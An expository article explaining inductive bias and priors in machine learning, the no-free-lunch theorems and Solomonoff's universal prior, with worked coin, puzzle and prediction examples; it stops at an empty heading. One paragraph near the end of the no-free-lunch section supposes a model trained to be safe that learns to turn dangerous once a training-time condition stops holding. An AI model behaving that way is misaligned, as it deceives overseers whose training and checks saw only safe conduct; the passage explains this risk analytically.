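# Priors and inductive biases in machine learning, and how they shape the generality of learned systems

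## Priors, inductive bias and the ways builders supply them

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one a programmer wrote. Many different rules will fit a finite set of examples equally well but disagree about new cases, so the program needs something besides the examples to choose among them. Researchers call this the learner's inductive bias, or a prior when they express it in probabilities. A learner needs some bias to have grounds for predicting one thing over another, so the word doesn't imply unfairness or a mistake here. The people who build a system supply its bias, on purpose or not, and much of the system's success on unfamiliar tasks depends on what they supplied.

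### Three observations and too many rules

Suppose a function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and we have observed that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people guess that it leaves every number unchanged, and so sends 0 to 0. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses this example and gives an alternative, x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), calculated modulo 19, so that numbers wrap around after 18 as hours do on a clock. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so this function also fits the observations, but it sends 0 to 9. There are 19^16 functions that fit (about 288 quintillion), and equal numbers of them send 0 to each of the 19 possible values.

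Each candidate function is a hypothesis, and the set of hypotheses that a learner can represent and choose from is its hypothesis class. Making the class smaller can single out one hypothesis, but which one depends on the class. If the learner may use only straight lines, 361 hypotheses remain, and the only one that passes through all three points is the function that returns its input unchanged. There are also 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, and the only one that passes through all three points is the odd rival. The cubic class feels like a cheat, and Ebtekar and colleagues did construct it after looking at the data. But the observations fit both classes equally well, so the preference for straight lines came from the person who chose the class.

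### Bayes' rule and a coin

Bayes' rule says how a learner should combine a preference of this kind with evidence:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

Here h is a hypothesis and D the data. P(h), the prior, is the weight the learner gives h before seeing the data. P(D | h), the likelihood, is the probability of the data if h is true. P(h | D), the posterior, is the weight h has afterwards. P(D) is the same for every hypothesis and only makes the weights add up to one.

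Suppose a coin is either fair or a trick coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and ten tosses give eight heads and two tails. A fair coin produces that sequence with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.00098. The trick coin produces it with probability 0.8^8 × 0.2^2, or about 0.0067. Dividing the second probability by the first shows that the tosses favour the trick coin by a factor of about 6.9.

People can dispute the starting probabilities. Mara found the coin in a magician's box, so she gives the two hypotheses 50% each. Multiplying her even odds by 6.9 raises the probability of the trick coin to 87%. Josef got the coin as change in a shop, so he gives the trick coin only 1%. The same factor turns his odds of 1 to 99 into about 7 to 99, a probability of 6.5%. For the eleventh toss, Mara forecasts heads with probability 0.76 and Josef with 0.52, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

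In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (Ting, 2025) still bases its review of neural networks on this definition. A prior is a bias in this sense, since Mara and Josef saw the same tosses and differ only in their priors. Describing a bias as a prior is harder, because many learners contain no explicit probabilities. But we can treat a learner's tendency to settle on some functions, among all those that fit, as a prior over functions. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes inductive bias this way. The translation is a little loose, because a learner that stops searching early also has a bias and there may be no tidy distribution behind it, but it lets us discuss both kinds of learner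 in the same terms.

### Hard constraints and soft preferences

Lena is certain that shops never hand out trick coins, so she gives the trick-coin hypothesis a prior of exactly zero. Suppose the coin keeps landing heads 80% of the time. As the flips continue, each person gives the trick-coin hypothesis the following probabilities.

| | Prior | After 10 tosses | After 20 | After 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
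| Mara | 50% | 87% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Josef | 1% | 6.5% | 32% | 96% |
| Lena | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Josef has a soft preference for the fair coin, and forty tosses are enough to reverse it. Lena has a hard constraint. Bayes' rule multiplies her prior by the likelihood, so any hypothesis she gives zero probability stays at zero whatever she observes. *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) makes the general point that a model that wrongly rules out a hypothesis can never correct the error, however many observations it receives, whereas a model that gives every hypothesis some weight can recover.

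Overcoming a soft preference takes data, though. If a coin really is a trick coin, each toss multiplies the odds that it is one by about 1.2 on average, so a prior of one in a million needs roughly seventy tosses to reach even odds. Seventy tosses are easy to collect, but if each toss were a clinical trial, a prior of one in a million would in practice be little different from zero.

Mara also has a hard constraint, because she considers only two kinds of coin. If this one has heads on both sides, she will become sure that it is the trick coin, and her forecast for heads will stay at 80% however many more heads she sees. The usual remedy is a prior that covers every possible chance of heads. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard one, the Beta distribution, which has two settings, α and β. After k heads in n tosses, the forecast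 for heads is (α + k) / (α + β + n), so α and β act like counts of imaginary earlier heads and tails. Eight heads in ten tosses give a forecast of 75% if both settings are 1, and 53% if both are 50. In either case, the forecast for a two-headed coin will approach 100% after enough tosses.

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that builders can mostly do without hard constraints. He fitted three curves with polynomials, which are sums of powers of x. One model allowed powers up to 2, another allowed powers up to 15, and a third also allowed powers up to 15 but with a penalty that grew with the power. The penalised model matched or beat the others on every curve and at every amount of data, because it used the high powers only when the data required them. The case for a hard constraint depends on the constraint being correct. In *Evaluation and Selection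 of Biases in Machine Learning*, Gordon and desJardins (1995) call a bias strong if it leaves few hypotheses and correct if the true one is among them. A strong bias that is correct greatly reduces the data needed, because there are fewer hypotheses to rule out, but one that is incorrect excludes the true hypothesis, so the learner can't find it however much data it gets.

### How builders supply a bias

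The builder's most visible choice is what the system can represent. In Gordon and desJardins's toy-block example, a small blue cube sits still on a table and a small red sphere rolls off. A learner that describes blocks by size and colour may conclude that small blue blocks are stable, while one that uses only shape will conclude that cubes are. Both rules fit the observations but give different predictions for a small blue sphere. In a neural network, which passes numbers through layers of simple units with adjustable weights, the corresponding choice is the architecture, meaning which units connect to which and what each one computes. Ting puts fully connected networks at the permissive end, since they build in almost no assumptions about the data and need a great deal of it. A convolutional network for images, by contrast, builds in the assumption that the same small filter is useful everywhere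 in the picture. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) lists depth as an assumption too, namely that complicated functions are compositions of simpler ones.

Builders choose an architecture, but they may not know what inductive biases it brings. Teney and colleagues took the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and changed only its non-linearities, the small fixed functions between the layers of weights. They tuned these to one task, froze them and retrained the network from scratch. On four-digit addition, the altered network learned two to three times faster. Few of the gains carried over to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the altered networks did worse than the standard transformer. On ordinary text and code, the gains were small but transferred much better. Non-linearities can therefore act as a strong assumption about the world,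 even though hardly anyone would think of them as one.

Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures error, and a builder can add a penalty, or regulariser, for weights of an unwanted kind. Wilson's polynomial shows how close this is to a prior. Its loss is

−log p(y | f(x, w)) + Σ γ^j w_j²

where w_j is the coefficient on the j-th power of x and γ is greater than 1. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule turns the product of likelihood and prior into a sum, and the two terms of the loss are the two parts of that sum with the sign reversed. The penalty therefore corresponds to a bell-shaped prior around zero for each coefficient, with a narrower bell for higher powers. If γ is 2, the tenth power pays 1,024 times as much as the constant term for a coefficient of the same size. This is about as deliberate as a bias gets, and it comes with a dial. The catch is that the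 penalty applies to weights, while generalisation depends on the functions that the weights produce. Wilson traces a well-known textbook result, that Bayesian comparison favours polynomials of middling order, to a prior that treated all the coefficients alike.

Builders give far less thought of this kind to the optimiser, the procedure that changes the weights step by step. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) complain that builders mostly choose one for speed. The choice matters because a neural network's training error has many low points, and different optimisers reach different ones. In a simple bowl-shaped problem, they would all reach the same one. Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another. Networks trained with Shampoo kept more of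 their performance on the earlier versions than those trained with AdamW, a common optimiser, even when both started from identical weights.

The starting weights also matter, at least under some training recipes. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from random weights of different overall size. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the basic optimiser, at a low learning rate, every version fitted over 99.5% of the training pictures, but accuracy on new pictures ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data left the gap almost unchanged. Adam, a more adaptive optimiser, cut it to 4.3 points, and a well-tuned version of stochastic gradient descent removed it and reached 94.2% accuracy. The experiments used small networks and one set of small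 photographs, but they suggest fairly clearly that this bias is mostly accidental and quite controllable once measured.

Mitchell's definition of bias excludes the training examples themselves, but a builder can introduce a bias by choosing them. For example, adding a mirror image of every photograph under the same label trains a network to treat left and right alike, without any change to its architecture. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) lists manipulation of the training data among the ways to introduce a bias. In language models, the choice of data may matter more than the builder's other choices. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) examined what determines how a model's error on one body of text relates to its error on other data and tasks. It found that the pretraining data determined the trend, while model size, optimiser settings and even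 a switch from transformers to a quite different architecture generally had little effect. Mirroring photographs adds a specific, intended bias, but builders can select a huge text collection only in outline, because no one can read it all, and most of the preferences in it go unexamined.

Pretraining, the long first phase on general data, turns those preferences into a prior for whatever comes later. Mara's 87% after ten tosses is her prior for the eleventh, and a pretrained model likewise carries what it learned from one body of data to the next. Gupta and colleagues measured such a prior in small open language models from 2023 and 2024. They used fifty different wordings to prompt for the result of a coin toss, and every model favoured heads. Models without instruction training gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, even when the prompt stated a different figure for the coin. Listing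 actual tosses in the prompt was much more effective. The forecasts then moved roughly as Bayes' rule requires, with somewhat more weight on recent tosses, and most of the remaining error came from the poor starting point. Builders choose pretraining for broad ability, but it also gives models thousands of particular expectations, including some that builders presumably didn't want, such as the bias towards heads. Builders can shift these expectations afterwards more easily with examples than with instructions.

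The last way builders can supply priors is after training, through a harness, which is the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do. A harness includes the standing instructions, the tools and the handling of long histories, and it changes the model's answers without changing its weights. In *The FIL Hypothesis*, Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026) used a harness to pass on the habits of expert programmers. Their system had language models write code for graphics processors in stages, first getting it to run, then making it correct, then making it fast, with extended prompts and worked examples at each stage. This beat the existing methods across several sizes of model.

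How much a harness matters seems to depend on how much knowledge of the task goes into it. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three general-purpose coding harnesses and found no consistent winner. Where they had enough data to set a limit, two harnesses differed by no more than 2 to 5 points. There were exceptions, as the harness OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 with another. Results vary more on interactive games like those in the benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which come with no instructions and no stated goal. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, had models write and twice revise their own harnesses for such games, and the results ranged from zero to nearly perfect. Systems designed with human steering already have top reported scores on the public games. A harness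 is the most deliberate way to supply a prior, since people write it line by line and can change it in an afternoon. Its effect is harder to control, because the same harness can help one model and hinder another.

### What counts as general

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet sorted generalisation by how new the situations are. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a familiar task, such as classifying a new photograph after training on thousands of labelled pictures of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation means handling a wide category of tasks without further human help, including situations the makers did not foresee. A household robot that could make coffee in any stranger's kitchen would have it. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before, and people are the usual example.

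Chollet also distinguished system-centric generalisation, where a situation is new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, where it is new to the people who built the system as well. The distinction matters because builders can supply a bias in many ways. A chess program may face a position it has never processed and still follow a plan its programmer worked out years ago. Similarly, a model may play an ARC-AGI-3 game for the first time inside a harness whose author has studied that game closely, in which case a high score is evidence about the model and the harness's author together.

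Two kinds of prior often come up in arguments about how a system could handle unforeseen tasks. A human prior is an expectation people have about the world, whether or not anyone has built it into a machine. One example is the expectation that an object still exists when out of sight. A universal prior, of the kind Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, gives some weight to every explanation that a computer program can express, and more weight to those with shorter programs.

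## Theorems on learning without prior assumptions

The no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner cannot start with no preferences and let the data decide everything. The name refers to the idea that a learner's gains on some problems are offset by losses on others. David Hume made the point informally in the eighteenth century, when he argued that past experience gives no logical guarantee about unobserved cases. The theorems formalize his argument by counting possible problems.

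### The proof by counting

Ebtekar and colleagues give a version with a short proof. If we have observed the correct output at m of n inputs, where m < n and each input has k possible outputs, then exactly k^(n−m) functions fit the observations. At any unobserved input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions give each possible output.

To see why, we can write a function as a list of n outputs, one for each input, with k possible values for each output. The observations fix m outputs and leave n − m free, so k^(n−m) functions fit them. Fixing one more output leaves n − m − 1 free, so k^(n−m−1) of those functions remain, whichever value we choose. The functions that fit the observations therefore split evenly among the k values.

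The earlier puzzle, with 4, 8 and 11 each sent to itself, has n and k equal to 19 and m equal to 3. That gives 19^16 functions that fit the data, of which 19^15 (about 15 quintillion) take each possible value at 0. A learner that answers 0 is right for one in 19 of the functions, and so is a learner that answers 9 or picks at random. No method of processing the data can improve on this, because all 19^16 functions produce the same three observations. Collecting more points doesn't help either. After 18 of the 19 points have been observed, 19 functions still remain, one for each value at the last point.

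### Why a uniform prior never learns

Someone who gives all the functions equal weight, to be fair to every hypothesis, learns nothing from the data about the value at 0. Bayes' rule removes the functions that conflict with the data and leaves the others equally likely, so each value at 0 has probability 19^15 / 19^16, or 1/19, the same as before the data. Ebtekar and colleagues show that a statistician who avoids priors does no better by drawing random functions that fit the data and testing each on some held-back points until one passes, because the function that passes is still random at all other points.

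A learner with a uniform prior over complete functions rules nothing out, but can't learn from data because the prior amounts to a firm belief that no point has anything to do with any other. In the coin example from the previous section, a uniform prior over every possible sequence of tosses gives exactly the same forecasts as Lena, who is certain that the coin is fair. These forecasts stay at 50% even after a thousand heads in a row. If the prior is instead uniform over the possible *chances* of heads, the forecasts follow the tosses. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) quotes the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who calls people with a uniform prior over complete functions "strongly biased" because they are certain in advance that the world is irregular.

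### Wolpert's comparison of whole algorithms

The best-known form of the theorem compares complete learning algorithms. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) counted errors only on inputs absent from the training data, so memorising that data does not reduce the measured error. He proved that for any two algorithms A and B, there are "as many" true functions on which A has the lower expected error as there are on which B does, when each function is weighted by the difference in error. *No Free Lunch Theorems*, a reference page that Martin Sewell maintains, lists four versions of the theorem, and in each of them all algorithms have the same average error. The versions average over either all true functions or all priors on them, and hold fixed either the exact training set or only its size.

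Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a small example that can be checked by hand. On each of three mornings, a learner predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on the previous mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in exactly one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. This is because, for any given rule, each pattern of hits and misses, such as right, wrong, right, occurs in exactly one history. The rule's first prediction and whether it was right determine the first outcome, that outcome determines the rule's next prediction, and so on.

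The consequence that bothers people most concerns cross-validation, which engineers routinely use to choose among algorithms. They hold back part of the data, train each candidate on the rest, and keep the one that does best on the part held back. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that does worst, yet the theorem implies that it beats ordinary cross-validation as often as it loses to it. Wolpert (2020) doesn't recommend anti-cross-validation, but argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the universal preference for ordinary cross-validation must correspond to some prior over problems, and that nobody has managed to write that prior down.

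The tie depends on counting all mistakes equally. If the 19 outputs are the quantities 0 to 18 and the penalty is the squared distance from the truth, always guessing 9 has an average penalty of 30, while always guessing 0 has an average penalty of 111. Guessing 9 does better because it is in the middle of the range, but it still involves learning nothing from the data.

### Past problems and evolution

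Meta-learning means training a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones from little data. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that meta-learning can't supply the system's first bias. The idea is similar to how most people would explain our preference for straight lines, which is that straight lines have served us well.

Suppose a learner faces N problems in a row and, to make its task easier, sees the whole correct function after each one. There are k^n possible functions, so we can number them from 0 to k^n − 1. The sequence of problems is then itself a function from each problem's position to the number of its correct function. The counting theorem applies to this function too, with N in place of n and k^n in place of k. After m problems, k^((N−m)n) continuations remain, split evenly among all the possible functions for the next problem. In the 19-point case, there are about 2 × 10^24 functions.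 Even if the first 99 correct functions were all straight lines, each possible function would be correct for the hundredth problem in equally many continuations.

Wolpert makes the same point with an example of two professors who design search algorithms. Smith's algorithms have beaten Jones's most of the time so far, and Jones's may be no better than random search. Without an assumption about which universes are likely, Smith's record is no reason to bet on Smith next time.

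Attributing our biases to evolution, another common answer, still requires an assumption about the starting population. Ebtekar and colleagues show this with a toy population of infinitely many creatures, each born with one fixed function on the 19 numbers. Each day brings a number, and only the creatures whose function returns it unchanged survive. After the numbers 4, 8 and 11, every survivor has a perfect record, but if the population began with all functions in equal shares, only one survivor in 19 gets through a new number on day four. Each function's share of the population corresponds to a hypothesis's probability, and selection updates these shares as Bayes' rule updates probabilities, so starting with equal shares is equivalent to assuming a uniform prior.

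A very small imbalance at the start changes the result completely. Suppose one creature in a million carries the function that returns every number unchanged, while the rest are spread evenly as before. If a new number comes each day, the survival rates are as follows.

| Day | Even start | One in a million favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.3% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 16% |
| 6 | 5.3% | 73% |
| 7 | 5.3% | 98% |

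So evolution can amplify a bias enormously, but only if one already exists. Ebtekar and colleagues think chemistry supplied the initial bias in real evolution, since molecules form simple computing arrangements more readily than complicated ones. That seems a plausible account of where our expectations came from. It doesn't justify applying them to the next problem, because it is an account of past success, which the meta-learning theorem already covers.

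### Real problems are not uniform

The usual objection to these theorems is that real problems aren't drawn evenly from all possible functions. Wolpert agrees, and describes the uniform average as a tool for proving things, not a claim about the world. But he denies that non-uniformity alone is a reason to prefer one algorithm over another. If the answer to every problem were the odd cubic from the 19-point puzzle, the distribution of problems would be about as far from uniform as possible, yet anyone who guessed straight lines would always be wrong. His average over priors generalises this, since as many priors favour B over A as favour A over B.

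Anyone who makes this objection therefore has to make the more specific assumption that the world departs from uniformity in a way that suits their learner, and will continue to do so. There is plenty of evidence for this, but all of it consists of past success. Ebtekar and colleagues make this point in response to Micah Goldblum and colleagues, who in 2024 attributed generalisation to a low complexity that real datasets and models share. It is still an assumption, though a good one that no builder could work without.

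Sterkenburg and Grünwald instead question why anyone should accept the uniform average. They argue that averaging this way assumes learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that all algorithms come out equal. They also doubt that it means much to assign a probability to a whole learning situation. Theirs is the stronger argument, but a weaker version of the theorem survives it because it needs no average. After the three observations, any rule that receives only data gives some answer for each of the 16 remaining points. There is a possible true function that differs from the rule's answer at every one of them. If that function is the true one, the rule gets all 16 wrong, while another rule that always outputs that function gets all 16 right.

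Therefore, no rule of this kind can succeed in every case where some rule succeeds. Some rules can still be better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point to results by Gordon Belot on predicting infinite sequences of zeros and ones, where for every learner there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and some further ones, so no learner is best.

### Justification relative to a model

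Sterkenburg and Grünwald's own answer is that people seldom run a standard algorithm on data alone. They also give it a model, which in the simplest case is a hypothesis class, and it is fair to ask only how well the algorithm does with the model it received. For empirical risk minimisation, which picks the hypothesis with the fewest training errors, there is a guarantee:

expected error ≤ lowest error in the class + √(ln |F| / 2n)

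Here |F| is the number of hypotheses in the class and n is now the number of training examples. With 1,000 hypotheses and 1,000 examples, the algorithm comes within about 6 percentage points of the best hypothesis. With a million hypotheses, the margin grows only to about 8 points. An algorithm that picks the hypothesis with the *most* training errors comes equally close to the worst one. The guarantee requires the examples to come independently from the same source as future cases, but it requires no assumption about which functions are likely. Cross-validation is similarly guaranteed to come close to the best of the candidates it chooses among, and anti-cross-validation is guaranteed to come close to the worst.

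This doesn't contradict Wolpert's result. If the labels are yes or no and every labelling of a large set of inputs is equally likely, then for nearly all labellings, every hypothesis in a small class is wrong about half the time. The best hypothesis is then almost as bad as the worst, so the guarantee holds but is of no use.

The guarantee can't be used to choose the class. The straight lines and the rigged cubics from the 19-point puzzle are equally numerous, so the formula gives the same result for both. The cubic class is the class of lines with x³ − 4x² added to every member. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that adding a fixed function to a whole class leaves a standard measure of its complexity unchanged, so this part of learning theory can show a builder that a class is too big but not that it is the wrong one.

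Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the model still needs a justification. They take some comfort from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that although every inference needs some assumption, there need not be a single assumption, such as the uniformity of nature, on which all inferences depend. An astronomer and a doctor can each defend an assumption specific to their own field. This argument is convincing for an engineer who picks a suitable model class for each task. It helps much less with a system meant for tasks its builders did not foresee, because nobody will be there to choose a new model when the task changes. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also concede that in deep learning it is hard to separate the method from the model.

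### A free lunch from short descriptions

In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) looked for one bias to use in every domain. They replaced the uniform prior with Solomonoff's and proved that some algorithm then beats chance when the labels are 0 or 1 and the learner has seen all but a fixed number of the inputs.

The proof uses the simple function that labels every input 1. Its program is short, so its weight stays above a fixed amount however many inputs there are. A function that matches it on all the training data but differs elsewhere needs extra code to specify where, and the weight of such functions shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. A learner that has seen only 1s should therefore predict 1. In all other cases, it can keep its expected error at or below 50%, so its overall expected error is below 50%.

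Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak". It proves that an advantage exists but not how large it is, and it applies only to a learner that has already seen nearly everything. They also describe an algorithm that does well on every compressible problem, given good training data, though a computer could only approach its answers in the limit. They warn that a non-uniform prior isn't enough by itself, because all algorithms still perform equally well under some symmetrical ones.

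Wolpert correctly replies that they have assumed a particular prior, which is consistent with his theorems. But their result weakens a conclusion that people often draw from the theorems, that every successful algorithm must be built for a particular domain, because a preference for short programs is not specific to any domain.

Such a preference also adds surprisingly little error on other functions. A yes-or-no function on N inputs is a list of N bits, and fewer than one in 1,024 of these lists have a description more than ten bits shorter than the list itself. If a learner never made a mistake on that small group, its error on all the other functions would only have to rise from 50% to 50.05% to restore the average that the theorem requires. Those other functions look essentially like coin tosses, and few people would have much reason to predict them.

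### What builders can take from the theorems

Making a system more flexible doesn't remove its need for a bias. Ebtekar and colleagues note that histograms can approximate any function, just as large enough neural networks can, so this ability doesn't by itself explain the success of neural networks, though people often cite it as the reason. Flexibility lets a network fit its training data, but something else has to account for its answers on new inputs.

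The same gap appears when developers train a model to behave safely. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a condition that holds throughout training but not once the model is in use. Every example of safe behavior then fits two rules equally well: "be safe" and "be safe while the condition holds and dangerous afterwards". More examples of the same kind won't distinguish the rules, so which one the model learns depends on its bias, or on new data gathered where the condition fails.

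So some of the bias has to come from outside the data. The proofs require only that the starting weights be uneven in a way that suits the problems to come. The preference can be broad or narrow, and it can come from any source. A programmer can supply a narrow one by writing out the principles of chess by hand, which is laborious. But in the toy population, an excess of one creature in a million was enough, and nobody had to design it.

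## How the Solomonoff prior works and what it guarantees

The universal prior is the best-known attempt at a bias broad enough for every domain. Ray Solomonoff first described it in a 1960 report. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he gave four versions of the idea, one of which used Bayes' rule with a prior based on the lengths of computer programs. He warned that the paper contained few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, made the theory exact around 1970, and Solomonoff published its main theorem in 1978.

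### Programs as explanations

In this theory, data is a sequence of 0s and 1s, and the task is to find the probability that the next symbol is a 1. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that we can turn most learning problems into this one, for example by writing out pictures and their labels one after another and predicting the next label.

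An explanation of a sequence is a program that prints it. To weigh the explanations, we need a reference machine, a computer that can run any program, including simulations of every other computer. We have to choose which machine to use, and critics of the theory object to this choice. *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1986) describes feeding the machine a program written by tossing a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Most programs written this way are meaningless. The universal prior of a sequence x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x.

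A particular program of 10 bits comes up with probability 2^−10, or 1 in 1,024, and one of 20 bits with a probability of about one in a million. Adding these up gives

M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p)

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x. To avoid counting the same program again with junk on the end, it includes only programs that would no longer print x if we cut off their last bits.

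Rathmanner and Hutter reach the same formula by treating all programs equally. Suppose every string of 20 bits has the same weight and we run each one as a program. A 5-bit program sits at the start of 32,768 of these strings, because the other 15 bits can be anything, while a 15-bit program sits at the start of only 32. The shorter program therefore gets 1,024 times the weight. The uniform prior in the previous section made learning impossible because it was uniform over functions. A prior that is uniform over programs gives simple functions much more weight, since far more programs compute them. Choosing to treat programs equally is still an assumption, so this result doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems.

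The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A thousand 9s have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them, while a thousand random digits have high complexity because the program has to contain nearly all of them. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, calls this measure a side product of Solomonoff's work on induction, though Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at it independently. M(x) is roughly 2^−K(x) because the shortest program usually contributes most of the sum. A program 10 bits longer adds only about a thousandth as much.

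This gives a reason to prefer the straight line in the 19-point puzzle. The program for the cubic x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) must include the numbers 4, 8 and 11, which takes about 13 bits, so the cubic starts with less than a thousandth of the weight of the straight line, which returns its input. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that picking out the cubic in advance would take as much information as the three observations. Anyone can still invent a theory to fit the data after seeing them, but writing the data into the theory lengthens its program and lowers its prior.

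### From weights to forecasts

Solomonoff's forecast for the next symbol is a ratio:

P(next symbol is 1) = M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

Here x1 means the sequence x followed by a 1. This is again Bayes' rule, with each new symbol ruling out the programs that printed something else in that position and the remaining programs keeping their relative weights. After 01010101, one remaining program prints 01 forever, and another prints 01 four times and then only 0s. The second program is longer because it must include the number four and an instruction for what follows, so it has less influence on the forecast.

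Many good explanations involve chance, such as a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. To include these, we can write the prior as a weighted average of predictors instead of programs that print one fixed sequence:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^−K(ν) × ν(x)

Each ν is a computable predictor, K(ν) is the length of its shortest program, and ν(x) is the probability it assigns to x. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that the two formulas agree up to a constant factor, because a mixture of fixed sequences can reproduce any computable pattern of chance. Levin's exact version also allows for programs that print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. Their probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one, and dividing by the sum in Solomonoff's ratio corrects for this. Nobody can compute any of these values exactly, because no general method can determine what every program will print.

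### The regret bound

Log loss, a standard score for forecasts, is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the symbol that came up. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit, 25% gives a loss of 2 bits, and 100% gives no loss. The total loss over a sequence x is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the whole of x. A predictor's regret is its extra loss compared with another predictor on the same data.

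Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a very short proof that a mixture has limited regret. Suppose the mixture ξ includes a predictor ν with weight w. The mixture's probability for x is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and one of the terms is w × ν(x). Therefore

ξ(x) ≥ w × ν(x)

and taking −log₂ of both sides gives

loss of ξ ≤ loss of ν + log₂(1/w)

However long the sequence is, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any predictor ν in the mixture by at most log₂(1/w) bits, where w is the prior weight of ν. In the universal prior, w is 2^−K(ν), so the limit is K(ν) bits, the length of the shortest program for ν.

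The proof doesn't depend on where the data come from, so the regret bound holds even if an adversary picks every symbol. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems because the bound only limits loss relative to other predictors. Always forecasting 50% loses exactly 1,000 bits on every sequence of 1,000 symbols, and any other predictor, including a universal one, loses more than that on average over all such sequences. The regret bound limits the universal predictor's extra loss to the few bits it takes to describe a fair coin, while on an orderly sequence it can save nearly all of the 1,000 bits.

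The proof doesn't depend on simplicity either, because it works for any positive weights. Sterkenburg argues that the prior is reliable because it covers every computable predictor, and he doubts that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, adds anything. He is right that a limit exists with or without a preference for simplicity, but the weights determine its size for each rival, and that size matters a great deal when data is limited.

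### Three builders and an alternating sequence

Suppose the data are 010101..., and three builders each design a predictor without knowing this. Ines has a hunch that the sequence will alternate, starting with 0, so she gives that rule a prior of one half and a fair coin the other half. Omar uses a universal prior in which the alternating rule takes 10 bits, so its weight is 1 in 1,024. Ruth is sure that the symbols are independent coin tosses, so she learns the chance of a 1 using the Beta prior from the first section, with both settings at 1.

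By the regret bound, Ines loses at most 1 bit in total and Omar at most 10. We can calculate the running totals by treating all of Omar's remaining weight as a fair coin. A real universal prior contains other programs that fit the sequence, which would reduce his loss a little. With this simplification, the total losses in bits are as follows.

| Symbols so far | Ines | Omar | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
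| 4 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 11.4 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 21.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 1,005 |

Ruth's predictor continues to lose about 1 bit per symbol forever because she has ruled out any rule that depends on the order of the symbols. It learns only that half of them are 1s.

Ines's human prior gives her a 9-bit advantage over Omar, which is large after four symbols but small after 1,000. After seeing 0101, Ines assigns a 97% probability to the next symbol being 0, while Omar assigns 51%. After twenty symbols, both are above 99.9%.

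Now suppose the sequence repeats 0011. The second symbol eliminates Ines's rule, leaving her with a fair coin, and after 1,000 symbols she has lost 1,001 bits. If the new rule takes 14 bits on Omar's reference machine, he loses at most 14. Because his prior is more general, he loses nearly 1,000 fewer bits than Ines here, after losing up to 9 more than she did when her guess was right.

Ines could also combine the two priors, giving half the weight to her own and half to Omar's. By the regret bound, she would then lose at most 1 bit more than the better of the two, which is at most 2 bits on the alternating sequence and 15 on the other. So a human prior adds very little loss as long as it is a soft preference inside a broad mixture. Builders who use a narrow class anyway usually do so because they can't search every program.

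### Convergence to the true probabilities

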